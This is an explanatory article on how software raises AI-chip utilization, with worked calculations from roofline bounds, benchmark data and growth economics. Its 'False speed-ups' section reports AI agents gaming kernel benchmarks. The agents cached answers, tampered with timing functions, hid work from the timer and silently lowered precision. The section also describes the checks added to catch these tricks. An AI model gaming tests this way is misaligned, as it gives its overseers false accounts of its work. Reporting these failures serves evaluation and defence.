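# Software optimization for AI chips: one-time gains, shorter lags and higher ceilings

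## Chips, kernels, utilization and the difference between a level and a growth rate

Software optimization for AI chips means rewriting the programs that run on a chip so that the same hardware does more useful arithmetic per second. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates, but some are custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use them to train AI models and then to run those models for customers, which is called inference. Hardly any chip reaches its specified speed in this work. Large training runs often reach between a third and a little over half of it, and better software can recover part of the rest without new chips.

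Until recently, human specialists did nearly all of this tuning. AI systems now do some of it, so the topic comes up in debates about economic growth and about takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If AI makes chips faster and faster chips make better AI, progress might keep accelerating, or it might stop after a few rounds at the limit of what a chip can do. Much depends on whether the software raises the level of performance once or lastingly raises its growth rate, a distinction economists have used for decades.

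### Kernels and peak throughput

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying or adding two matrices. Running a language model means running a long sequence of kernels. Most programmers never write one and instead use a framework such as PyTorch, whose ready-made kernels are hard to beat. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini write low-level GPU code for 59 benchmark problems. The code ran at 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch, measured by geometric mean.

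A chip's peak throughput is the most arithmetic operations per second it can perform, according to its specification, in a given number format. The BF16 format uses 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. Nvidia rates its H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, at about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and about 1,979 trillion in FP8. Halving the bits doubles the peak, so a peak figure is hard to interpret without its format.

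### Why chips fall short of the peak

Arithmetic needs numbers to work on, and the numbers sit in memory. The H100's memory can deliver about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. That sounds like plenty until one sets it beside the arithmetic rate: in the time one byte takes to arrive, the chip could do about 295 BF16 operations. Even if a kernel overlaps arithmetic and data movement perfectly, the slower of the two sets the pace:

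runtime ≥ max(operations ÷ peak throughput, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

This is the roofline bound, which Hari and colleagues credit to Samuel Williams and co-workers in 2009. On a chart of attainable speed against operations per byte, the line slopes up and then goes flat, like a roof. Engineers call a kernel on the slope memory-bound and one under the flat part compute-bound.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices requires about 137 billion operations, which take 139 microseconds at the H100's peak speed. Reading both inputs and writing the result moves about 101 million bytes, which takes 30 microseconds. Arithmetic is the slower part, so the kernel is compute-bound and could in principle run at that peak speed.

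Now suppose a separate kernel adds a third matrix of the same size to the product. The chip could do the 17 million additions in a tiny fraction of a microsecond, but the kernel again moves 101 million bytes, which again takes at least 30 microseconds. During that time the chip runs at less than 0.1% of its peak. Together, the two kernels take at least 169 microseconds.

A programmer can fuse the multiplication and addition into one kernel, which adds the third matrix to each piece of the product before writing that piece to memory. The product then doesn't have to be written out and read back. The fused kernel moves 134 million bytes in total, which takes 40 microseconds, and all of that can happen during the 139 microseconds of multiplication. The lower bound on time for the whole job drops from 169 to 139 microseconds, or 18%. Much kernel optimization is like this, saving time on the same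 chip for the same arithmetic.

Real kernels also fall short of the roofline bound, usually by some margin. Hari and colleagues call the bound a problem's "speed of light". They compute it from the operations and bytes the problem requires, and use a kernel's distance from it to help judge whether further tuning is worthwhile.

The simple bound covers one chip and its memory. Large models run on hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results, and some chips sit idle during the exchange. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Meta got 41% of the chips' BF16 peak when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. When Meta lengthened the training texts from 8,192 tokens to 131,072 (a token is a word or piece of a word), the share fell to 38% because the longer texts forced more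 traffic between machines. In SemiAnalysis's own FP8 runs of the smaller Llama 3 70B, the share fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on about 2,000, and the runs differed only in how many copies of the model trained side by side.

Utilization also falls when some processors have no work. An H100 has 132 processors, and a matrix kernel typically assigns each one tile of the result at a time. A job of 132 equal tiles takes one round, but adding one more tile requires a second round in which 131 processors are idle. Programmers can reduce this idle time by writing better scheduling code.

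Dividing a model among chips also changes the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic on each chip. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Patel and Nishball split each layer across four GPUs, even though eight share a fast connection. Splitting each layer across all eight would have cut one side of each chip's matrices from 3,072 to 1,536, leaving less arithmetic per byte moved.

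### Utilization, with one calculation

Utilization, u, is useful operations per second divided by peak throughput. For a whole model, it is usually called model FLOP utilization (MFU), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Repeated work does not count as useful, such as when training programs recompute intermediate results, which they often discard to save memory.

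The cost figures in Patel and Nishball are enough for a calculation. In December 2024, training GPT-3 in FP8 on a cluster of 128 H100s cost 54.2 cents per million tokens, at an assumed $1.42 per GPU-hour. So:

- One GPU-hour buys 1.42 ÷ 0.542 = 2.62 million tokens, or about 728 tokens per second.
- Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (two to run the model forward, four to work out the corrections), which for 175 billion parameters makes 1.05 trillion operations per token.
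- Each GPU therefore does about 764 trillion useful operations per second, and 764 ÷ 1,979 gives an MFU of 38.6%.

Patel and Nishball report 39.5%. The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. At this text length, attention adds nearly 3% to the operation count and raises the estimate to 39.7%.

The same cluster reached 54% utilization in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8, but it trained the model almost 50% faster in FP8 because that format has a higher peak speed. In FP8, 39.5% of 1,979 trillion operations per second is 782 trillion, while in BF16, 54% of 989 trillion is 534 trillion. Utilization figures are therefore comparable only within one format. FP8 also used less energy, at 2.46 joules per token against 3.63 in BF16.

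Utilization can change a lot within one number format. In January 2024, BF16 utilization on this benchmark was 34%. Over twelve months it rose to 54%, which gave 57% more training throughput from software alone, according to Patel and Nishball. Nvidia's engineers wrote better fused kernels and rewrote the routines for communication between chips to use fewer of each chip's processors. FP8 utilization rose less, from 29.5% to 39.5%.

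### Effective compute and its three factors

Effective compute measures how much AI capability a stock of chips can buy. It is a product:

effective compute = H · u · S

H is installed peak throughput, summed over all the chips in use. Multiplying it by utilization gives the useful operations those chips perform. S is algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from each unit of useful computation, and it excludes utilization. If a new training method reaches the same test results with half the useful operations, S doubles, even if every kernel runs as before.

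Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rate of a quantity is the rate of change of its logarithm. So the three growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of H + growth of u + growth of S

These are continuous rates. A quantity that triples each year has a growth rate of ln 3 = 1.10 per year.

The identity is true by definition, but it shows a difference among its factors. Companies can keep adding chips as long as they can pay for and power them, but utilization, u, is a fraction and cannot exceed 1. A fleet of chips at 0.30 utilization can multiply its useful work by at most 3.3 through better utilization. After that, the growth rate of u stays at zero.

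### Levels and growth rates

Robert Solow's 1956 model of economic growth gives the classic example of a change that raises growth only temporarily. A country saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in machines, each of which adds less output than the one before. Replacing worn machines and equipping a growing workforce takes investment equal to a fixed percentage of the capital stock every year. Capital per worker therefore rises until investment just covers those needs. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as technology improves, at a rate the model takes as given.

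Suppose the country permanently doubles its saving rate. In a textbook case, capital earns a third of income, and investment equal to 6% of the capital stock is needed each year to offset wear and keep pace with population growth and technical progress. Growth is then 2 percentage points higher at first, about 0.6 points higher after twenty years and about 0.1 points higher after fifty. Eventually growth returns to its old rate, with output 41% above its old path.

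Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, treated the distinction between growth effects and level effects as basic to thinking about policy. A growth effect changes the slope of an economy's long-run path, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing its slope. The standard example of a level effect is a change in the saving rate in Solow's model. Lucas thought people neglected the distinction, which is understandable because a policy that makes a country save more does raise measured growth for years.

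Growth effects do exist in theory. One of the models in the same paper has people dividing their time between producing and acquiring skills, with skill growing in proportion to the skill already there. Nothing in that process runs into diminishing returns, so a lasting increase in study time raises the growth rate itself. What separates this from Solow's case is the thing that the extra effort feeds into. (The corresponding possibility for chips is that extra compute feeds back into AI research.)

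With no such feedback, a rise in utilization is a level effect. Let installed peak compute triple every year, and let utilization across the whole fleet jump from 0.34 to 0.54 during the second year, as it did on the GPT-3 benchmark:

| Year | Installed peak (H) | Utilization (u) | Useful compute (H · u) | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | |
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 3.0× |
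| 2 | 9 | 0.54 | 4.86 | 4.8× |
| 3 | 27 | 0.54 | 14.58 | 3.0× |
| 4 | 81 | 0.54 | 43.74 | 3.0× |

Useful compute grows at 4.8× for only one year, because part of that growth cannot recur, but this is not visible in the year's total. An analyst who took 4.8× for a new trend would overshoot by a factor of 2.5 within two years. Real fleets mix chips of different ages, which spreads the jump over a longer period and makes the error easier to make.

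A chart with a linear scale also makes the one-time jump look like faster growth. Without the jump, useful compute would have been 3.06 in year 2 and 27.54 in year 4, so the gap between the two histories widens from 1.8 to 16.2. On a logarithmic scale, the two lines run parallel from year 2 onward, because useful compute with the jump stays 59% higher than without it.

### Turning a multiplier into months

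Parallel lines on a logarithmic chart have a convenient property: one can slide either of them sideways onto the other. If compute follows H₀ · e^(gt) and a software gain multiplies it by m, then

m · H₀ · e^(gt) = H₀ · e^(g(t + ln m / g))

A one-time software gain of factor m brings forward the growth curve of effective compute by ln m / g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. If compute triples every year, g is 1.10, so a 25% gain (m = 1.25) brings the curve forward by 0.223 ÷ 1.10 = 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months. A company that made this gain in March would have reached the same effective compute with its old software by the middle of May, as the chips it had on order arrived.

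The lead in months stays the same afterwards, but its size depends on which curve it is measured against. A fixed gain gives a shorter lead on a faster-growing curve, and effective compute grows faster than H alone because it also includes growth in algorithmic efficiency. If S doubled every year while H tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and the same 25% would give a lead of only 1.5 months.

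The formula also converts a delay into a multiplier, and chip sales data provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Assuming chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, it estimates that about 16 million of those were running, a ratio of 0.80. With yearly tripling, the formula gives 0.76 for a one-quarter delay. The two ratios are close, though chip sales do not grow smoothly enough for an exact match.

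### How fast installed compute is growing

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had tripled over 2025, and expected similar growth in 2026. Its earlier estimate, in data from January 2026, put the average growth since 2022 higher, at 3.3× a year.

The newest number is lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* carries a finding of November 2026 that compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year. A Russian-language news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains the comparison: peak 8-bit throughput of all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025, against the same total a year later. That is growth in the stock, which is what H stands for. At 2.6×, g falls from 1.10 to 0.96 and every gain is worth somewhat more time:

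| Gain in useful compute | Lead if compute triples yearly | Lead if compute grows 2.6× yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10× | 1.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.25× | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.57× | 4.9 months | 5.7 months |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 8.7 months |

The slower rate may well last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks new capacity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and finds that it has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If new capacity grows at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at that rate too, because older chips become a trivial share of the total. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. Yearly tripling is therefore now a slightly high assumption, but it still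 works as a round number, since correcting it changes the value of a 25% gain by less than two weeks.

In these estimates, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100 equivalents using its specified peak 8-bit rate, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. The count includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips.

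The November finding also covers agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task step by step, and there the divergence is large. In Epoch AI's standard case, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and only about 1,000 new ones to process. This requires moving many bytes for little arithmetic, which puts the work on the memory-bound side of the roofline. Estimated capacity for such work grew 4.6× over the year in which peak arithmetic grew 2.6×, mainly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved on memory and on the links between chips. In the identity, that extra factor of 1.8 would count as higher utilization, although it came from hardware rather than software. The capacity figure is also an estimate of what the hardware could do. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

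### Three places where software can act

Programmers can usually close some of that shortfall over time. A new chip starts at its launch utilization, u₀, and climbs toward its mature utilization, ū, as engineers tune the software for it. The maturation lag, τ, is the time constant of that climb. Illustrative values close to the GPT-3 benchmark are 0.30 for u₀, 0.55 for ū and one year for τ. The ceiling is above both utilization figures and is the fastest the chip could produce a given result with a stated algorithm and number format.

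A one-time gain in utilization raises ū, so a chip with fully tuned software does more useful work than one did before the gain. Faster maturation leaves ū unchanged but shortens τ, so a chip spends less of its working life below ū. A change in the algorithm or the number format raises the ceiling, so the chip can produce the same result in less time than the old roofline bound allowed.

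## A one-time rise in utilization

A one-time rise in utilization occurs when better code raises mature utilization (ū) while the chip, algorithm and number format stay the same, so the ceiling does not change.

Utilization cannot pass 1, so a workload that now runs at utilization u can speed up by at most a factor of 1/u. If utilization climbs from u to u_T over T years, its average contribution to growth is

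ln(u_T ÷ u) ÷ T ≤ ln(1/u) ÷ T

If utilization starts at 0.40 and software reaches the chip's full rated speed after ten years, which is unrealistically good, the improvement adds ln 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.092 a year to logarithmic growth, or 9.6% compounded. Installed compute that triples every year has a logarithmic growth rate of ln 3 = 1.10, twelve times as high.

| Utilization now | Largest possible gain | Largest average contribution over ten years | Lead if compute triples yearly |
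|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.3× | 0.120 a year | 13 months |
| 0.40 | 2.5× | 0.092 a year | 10 months |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 0.060 a year | 6.5 months |
| 0.74 | 1.35× | 0.030 a year | 3.3 months |

Over a short period the limit matters much less. A company that raised utilization from 0.40 to 0.80 in a single year would double its useful compute, on top of whatever its new chips added, though it could not double utilization again.

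For many kernels, 1/u also greatly overstates the possible speed-up. A kernel's maximum speed-up is its present runtime divided by its roofline bound. This ratio equals 1/u for a compute-bound kernel and is smaller for a memory-bound one. The matrix addition in the earlier example runs at under 0.1% of peak compute even when it uses the full memory bandwidth. At that point it cannot run any faster, although 1/u is more than 1,000.

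### A week of tuning on attention

Attention is a good place to look for the limit of utilization gains, because engineers have tuned few kernels as hard. A text of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. Writing that table to memory would make the kernel memory-bound. FlashAttention kernels avoid this by working through the table in blocks and keeping only running totals. The two leading versions for Nvidia's Blackwell chips each took months of manual work. They are FlashAttention-4, which is open source, and the version in cuDNN, Nvidia's closed library of tuned kernels.

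In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) had an AI coding agent try to beat both on a B200, a Blackwell chip. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and could read hardware manuals, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and all its own earlier versions. A candidate that gave wrong results scored zero, and a new version was recorded only if it was at least as fast as the best so far. When the agent stalled or repeated itself, a supervising mechanism reviewed the history and proposed other directions.

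Over seven days without human help, the agent tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. On causal attention, where each token uses only earlier ones (as in most language models), the final kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 but only 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without that restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and about as fast on short ones. The gain over the best existing code was therefore at most 3.5%. Chen and colleagues later tested the kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, most of which the agent had never tuned for. There it averaged 10% faster than cuDNN and about 3% faster than FlashAttention-4, the faster of the two existing kernels in that test.

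Progress came in jumps, separated by runs of versions that made no measurable difference. The largest of the three jumps that Chen and colleagues analyse in detail illustrates the kind of improvement still available in such a kernel. Attention turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, after subtracting the largest score to prevent overflow. A kernel that works in blocks has only the largest score so far, so it must rescale its running totals whenever a larger one turns up. Version 19 checked at every block whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check made groups of threads wait for one another. Version 20 dropped the check and always multiplied, by 1 when nothing had changed. The extra multiplications took almost no time, and the kernel ran 8.1% faster on unrestricted attention and 1.6% faster on causal attention.

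After that, the agent found few gains this large. Versions 30 and 33 brought gains of 1.1% and 2.1% on unrestricted attention and almost none on causal attention. Chen and colleagues see diminishing returns, though they don't claim that the kernel is optimal.

### What remains below the peak

The best AVO result was 1,668 trillion operations per second in BF16. The B200's rated peak in that format is about 2,250 trillion, so utilization was 74%, and raising it further can give a speedup of at most 1.35× (the 1/u bound).

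People have since used up some of that. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 cases in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, a September draft from Meta and Colfax Research. Their main idea goes a step beyond the agent's version 20. Subtracting the same constant from every score in a row leaves the final weights unchanged, so for unrestricted attention they fix the constant in advance and never rescale.

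Their top speed, on unrestricted attention, was 1,787 trillion operations per second, or 79% of the rated peak. The peak is 1.26 times that speed, which leaves room for only three more gains of 7.3%. The AVO tests used different power settings and software, so the two top speeds aren't directly comparable.

The 7.3% average covers a gain of 11.7% for unrestricted attention and 3.1% for causal attention, counting the forward pass and the backward pass that training requires. The forward pass for causal attention got 1.5% slower. The new kernel also loses some accuracy, because in the unrestricted case it replaces exact exponentials with an approximation that takes less compute. Its largest relative error in one of the quantities used in training was about six times that of FlashAttention-4, though both kernels passed the same accuracy test. On a strict reading of the definition, part of the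 speed gain would therefore count as the result of a change in the arithmetic.

Programmers probably can't get all of the remaining 1.26×, because the chip can slow down under heavy load. Reaching the rated peak requires a clock speed of about 1.86 GHz. By the cycle counts that Stashuk and colleagues use, each of the chip's 148 processors can do 8,192 BF16 operations per cycle, and 148 × 8,192 × 1.86 billion is about 2,250 trillion. When Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) profiled a B200 in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, it ran at about 1.6 GHz during large matrix multiplications and 1.94 GHz during a lighter kernel.

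In one profile, Stashuk and colleagues found the matrix units busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. At the same clock speed and with the same arithmetic to do, removing every idle cycle would make the kernel only 3.7% faster. The profile comes from a different run, which had less power available than the record run. But if the matrix units were equally busy during the record run, the clock must have been near 1.53 GHz, and the 1.26× shortfall splits into about 1.22× from the slower clock and 1.04× from idle cycles. Better code might recover some clock speed by using less energy per operation, but most of the 1.22× seems to come from limits on power and cooling.

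### Kernels with more room

Chen and colleagues ran the same agent on several other kernels, for a day or a week each, and the results are much less uniform:

| Kernel | Existing code | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | cuDNN (Nvidia) | up to 1.035× |
| Triangle attention, from the protein model AlphaFold | cuEquivariance (Nvidia) | about 1.05× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication in a 4-bit format | OpenAI's Triton version | 1.10× |
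| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 1.49× |
| FP8 mixture-of-experts layer | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 1.60× |
| GatedDeltaNet, a cheaper relative of attention | Flash Linear Attention | up to 4.1× |

The most likely explanation is that engineers had put less work into the kernels further down. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues describe all the existing versions as expert-engineered. But engineers have refined attention through four generations of FlashAttention, while GatedDeltaNet is a recent design. The GatedDeltaNet test also ran on the newer B300, so some of the 4.1× gain may come from comparison with a library that was not yet fully optimized for that chip.

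A kernel's reported speedup depends at least as much on the baseline as on the kernel itself. Luo and colleagues had AI agents write a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The kernel was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, which was written to define the correct output rather than to run fast. In a contest's official evaluation, it was 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of tuned kernels.

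Another of their kernels, which picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, was 1,101 times as fast as its PyTorch reference. If the whole gain had come from higher utilization, the reference must have been running at less than 0.1% of peak. But part of it came from doing less work, which can be a good optimization but isn't a rise in utilization. When a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the answer is all of them, so the new kernel skips the scoring that the reference still carries out.

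### Scoring the distance to the limit

A speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing how far the starting code was from the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark around that distance. It has 235 kernel problems for the B200, which the Nvidia team took from 124 AI models. For each problem, a program works out the roofline bound from the PyTorch code and calls it T_SOL (for "speed of light"). If T_b is the runtime of a fixed baseline and T_k that of the new kernel, the score is

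S = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5. A kernel that runs in 75 microseconds has closed half the gap and scores 0.67, one that runs in 60 scores 0.83, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Incorrect kernels score 0.

Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agents on all the problems, with the PyTorch reference as the baseline, and got a median score of 0.732 in results from March 2026. A score of S means that (1 − S) ÷ S of the gap is still open, so a kernel with the median score had closed about 63% of its gap. The median was lowest for single operations, at 0.688, and highest for inference kernels from FlashInfer-Bench, at 0.789.

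The speed-up still possible at a given score depends on the baseline. If the PyTorch code took twice as long as the limit, a kernel with a score of 0.732 could still get 1.37 times faster. If PyTorch took ten times as long as the limit, a kernel with the same score could get 4.3 times faster. Speed-up over PyTorch is a poor guide to the remaining distance to the limit. Across the benchmark the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.10), and some kernels that were ten times faster than PyTorch were still more than ten times slower than the limit.

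Skilled programmers could probably use some of this room without much difficulty, because the agents that produced these figures could write only PyTorch and standard Python, with no low-level code of their own. The limits are also estimates, computed from the shapes of the matrices and not the values in them, so they miss data-dependent shortcuts that could beat the limit. Throttling can instead put the limit out of reach, although the tests hold the clock at 1.5 GHz to reduce that problem.

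### From one kernel to a whole training run

The results so far are for single kernels, but a company that trains a model cares about the whole run. Google DeepMind (2025) reported figures for both in training its Gemini models. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law connects the two. If a kernel takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the new running time is

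(1 − p) + p ÷ s

as a fraction of the old one, so the saving is p · (1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, p comes out at 0.053. The kernel took about 5% of the training time. There is a small ambiguity here, because the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov, in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, spoke of improving the kernel's running time by 23%. If that means 23% less time, p is 0.043.

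Either way, even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. If installed compute triples yearly, cutting training time by 1% brings the curve forward by a little over three days. A 23% speed-up of the entire run would have brought it forward by more than two months.

The same arithmetic applies to the kernel gains above. The table gives the speed-up of a whole job:

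| Kernel's share of running time | Kernel 1.105× as fast | Kernel 1.6× as fast | Kernel 4.1× as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.005× | 1.02× | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.02× | 1.08× | 1.18× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.05× | 1.23× | 1.61× | 2× |

In its best case, AVO ran 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which would make the whole model about 2% faster if attention takes a fifth of the running time. Attention's share grows with the length of the text, so the gain would be larger for a model that processes whole books. A big improvement in a whole training run, like the H100's rise from 34% to 54% utilization during 2024, requires engineers to speed up many parts at once.

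In an update on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make its machine-learned force fields, which predict how atoms push and pull on one another, train and run roughly four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speedup requires improving parts of the code that account for at least 75% of the original running time. When a whole workload speeds up this much, the old code was usually slow nearly everywhere.

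### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

The largest such figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At each model release, the company asks its new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

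The 52× speedup is consistent with the 1/u bound if the starting code was very slow. The bound limits a program at 0.40 utilization to a gain of 2.5×. For a rise in utilization alone to produce 52×, the code must have started below 2% of peak, and if the tuned version reached a realistic 0.55, it started at about 1%. A small model in simple code could well run that badly, because its matrices are small and the chip may spend more time idle between kernels than calculating. By Amdahl's law, the changes must also have affected at least 98% of the running time.

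Higher utilization may not account for all of the 52× gain. Claude may also have lowered the numerical precision or removed unnecessary work, if the correctness checks allowed it, and either change would raise the ceiling. If the starting code was at 0.40 utilization, those changes would have had to supply about 21× of the 52×. The actual split depends on the starting utilization, which Anthropic does not report.

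Still, most of the multiple probably reflects the unoptimized starting code. The AVO agent, running on a Claude model from earlier the same year, worked for a week and beat cuDNN by at most 3.5%. The tasks differ in other ways, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic notes that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The test does measure progress between models well, since they all face the same task, and going from 3× to 52× in eleven months is a large improvement in skill at this kind of work. But this doesn't imply that Anthropic's production training, which its engineers have already tuned, could be sped up by anything close to 52×.

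### False speed-ups

Some reported speed-ups never happened. In early runs on the mixture-of-experts kernel, Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups above 1,000×. The test program repeatedly timed the kernel on inputs at the same memory addresses, so the agent had written code that computed the answer once, stored it and returned it on every later call. The results were correct, but the timings didn't measure how fast the kernel computed them. After Luo and colleagues banned such tricks, the kernel's final speed-up was 93×.

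This isn't rare. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%. The most common fault, found in 259 of them, was doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required and converting the result back afterwards. Such a kernel is faster, but the chip's maximum speed is also higher at lower precision, and the submission doesn't disclose the change. In 134 cases the code tampered with the timing functions, and in 100 it moved work to where the timer didn't measure it. The benchmark now gives kernels fresh inputs at new addresses, checks that the timing functions are unchanged and uses a language model to look for suspicious patterns in the code.

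The size of a speed-up is a poor guide to whether it is genuine, since the token-selecting kernel passed its checks with a 1,101× speed-up. Comparing the runtime with the hardware limit is more reliable. Lin and colleagues treat any runtime below the limit as a reason to inspect both the submission and the calculation of the limit. The matrix multiplication in the earlier H100 example takes at least 139 microseconds by the standard method, so a reported time of 20 microseconds would mean that either the kernel is doing something else or the timing is wrong.

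## Faster arrival at mature efficiency on each new chip

Engineers can also reach a chip's final performance sooner without raising it. This shortens the maturation lag (τ) but leaves launch utilization (u₀) and mature utilization (ū) unchanged.

### The climb on one chip

A simple curve describes utilization at age a, in years since the chip came into use:

u(a) = ū − (ū − u₀) · e^(−a/τ)

At age zero the exponential equals 1, so the chip runs at u₀. As the exponential shrinks toward zero, utilization approaches ū. The software closes 63% of the gap after a time τ and 95% after 3τ, so with a lag of one year, closing 95% of the gap takes three years. The smooth curve is an approximation, because real software improves in jumps with each new release.

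With u₀ = 0.30 and ū = 0.55, the curve gives:

| Age of chip | Utilization if τ = 1 year | Utilization if τ = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 months | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 year | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 2 years | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Over a long life, the shortfall totals (ū − u₀) · τ. For a one-year lag, this is 0.25 years of work at peak speed, or 5.5 months at mature efficiency. For a three-month lag, it is 1.4 months at mature efficiency. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its chip sales estimates, puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at probably three to six years. Over such a life, a one-year lag reduces the work a chip does by between 8% and 14%.

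A higher launch value also raises efficiency in the first months, so it is easy to mistake for a shorter lag. Suppose a chip runs at 0.46 three months after launch. It may have started at 0.30 with a three-month lag, or at 0.43 with a one-year lag. That measurement alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but one taken a year after launch can, because the chip with the three-month lag would be at 0.55 and the chip with the one-year lag at 0.51.

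The two improvements probably call for different work. To raise u₀, engineers have to write good software before the chip ships, or the chip has to resemble its predecessor closely enough for old kernels to run well. To shorten τ, they have to tune faster once they have the hardware.

Economists make a similar distinction for technology in general. In the growth model of Comin and Hobijn's *Adoption Lags, Implementation Gaps, and Economic Growth*, users of a new technology choose when to adopt it, how productively to start, and how much of its potential to leave for learning on the job.

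A company could tune its chips quickly and still level off at a low ū. Countries have followed a similar pattern in adopting technology. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), differences between countries in how long they take to adopt new technologies have narrowed over the last 200 years, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use each technology has widened.

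### Delay and catch-up

The economics of such lags goes back to Nelson and Phelps (1966), who argued in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* that educated managers adopt new techniques sooner. In their example of American farmers, a well-educated farmer could judge the advice in farm journals, while one with less schooling was prudent to wait until the new method had worked for his friends.

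Nelson and Phelps proposed two models of how the level of technology in practice, A, follows the theoretical level, T. T is the level producers would use if every new technique spread instantly, and it grows at a constant rate λ.

In the delay model, practice is where theory was w years ago:

A(t) = T(t − w) = T₀ · e^(λ(t − w))

Cutting the delay by Δ years multiplies the level of technology in practice, A, by e^(λΔ) and leaves its growth rate at λ. If theory advances 2% a year and the delay falls from 15 years to 10, technology in practice ends up 10.5% higher than it would have been, and still grows 2% a year.

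In the catch-up model, practice closes a share Φ of the gap each year:

dA/dt = Φ · (T − A)

When the gap between practice (A) and theory (T) is wide, A grows faster than T. This narrows the gap and slows A's growth until both grow at λ. A then stays at Φ/(Φ + λ) times T. With λ at 2% and Φ at 10%, practice settles at 83% of theory. Doubling Φ raises this to 91%, but A's growth still returns to 2%.

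Nelson and Phelps themselves found the catch-up model somewhat more realistic. They thought it unreasonable to assume that the delay would be the same no matter how profitable the unused techniques were, or that better education would shorten it immediately.

The catch-up model also fits chips better, mainly because people use a new chip before its software is ready. The chip starts at 0.30 and improves from there. If T is a fixed ū and Φ is 1/τ, the catch-up equation produces exactly the age curve above. The curve's shape is also plausible, since we can expect engineers to fix the largest inefficiencies first.

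The delay model suits the time before a chip is switched on. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. With a delay of two quarters instead of one, about 12 million H100 equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million.

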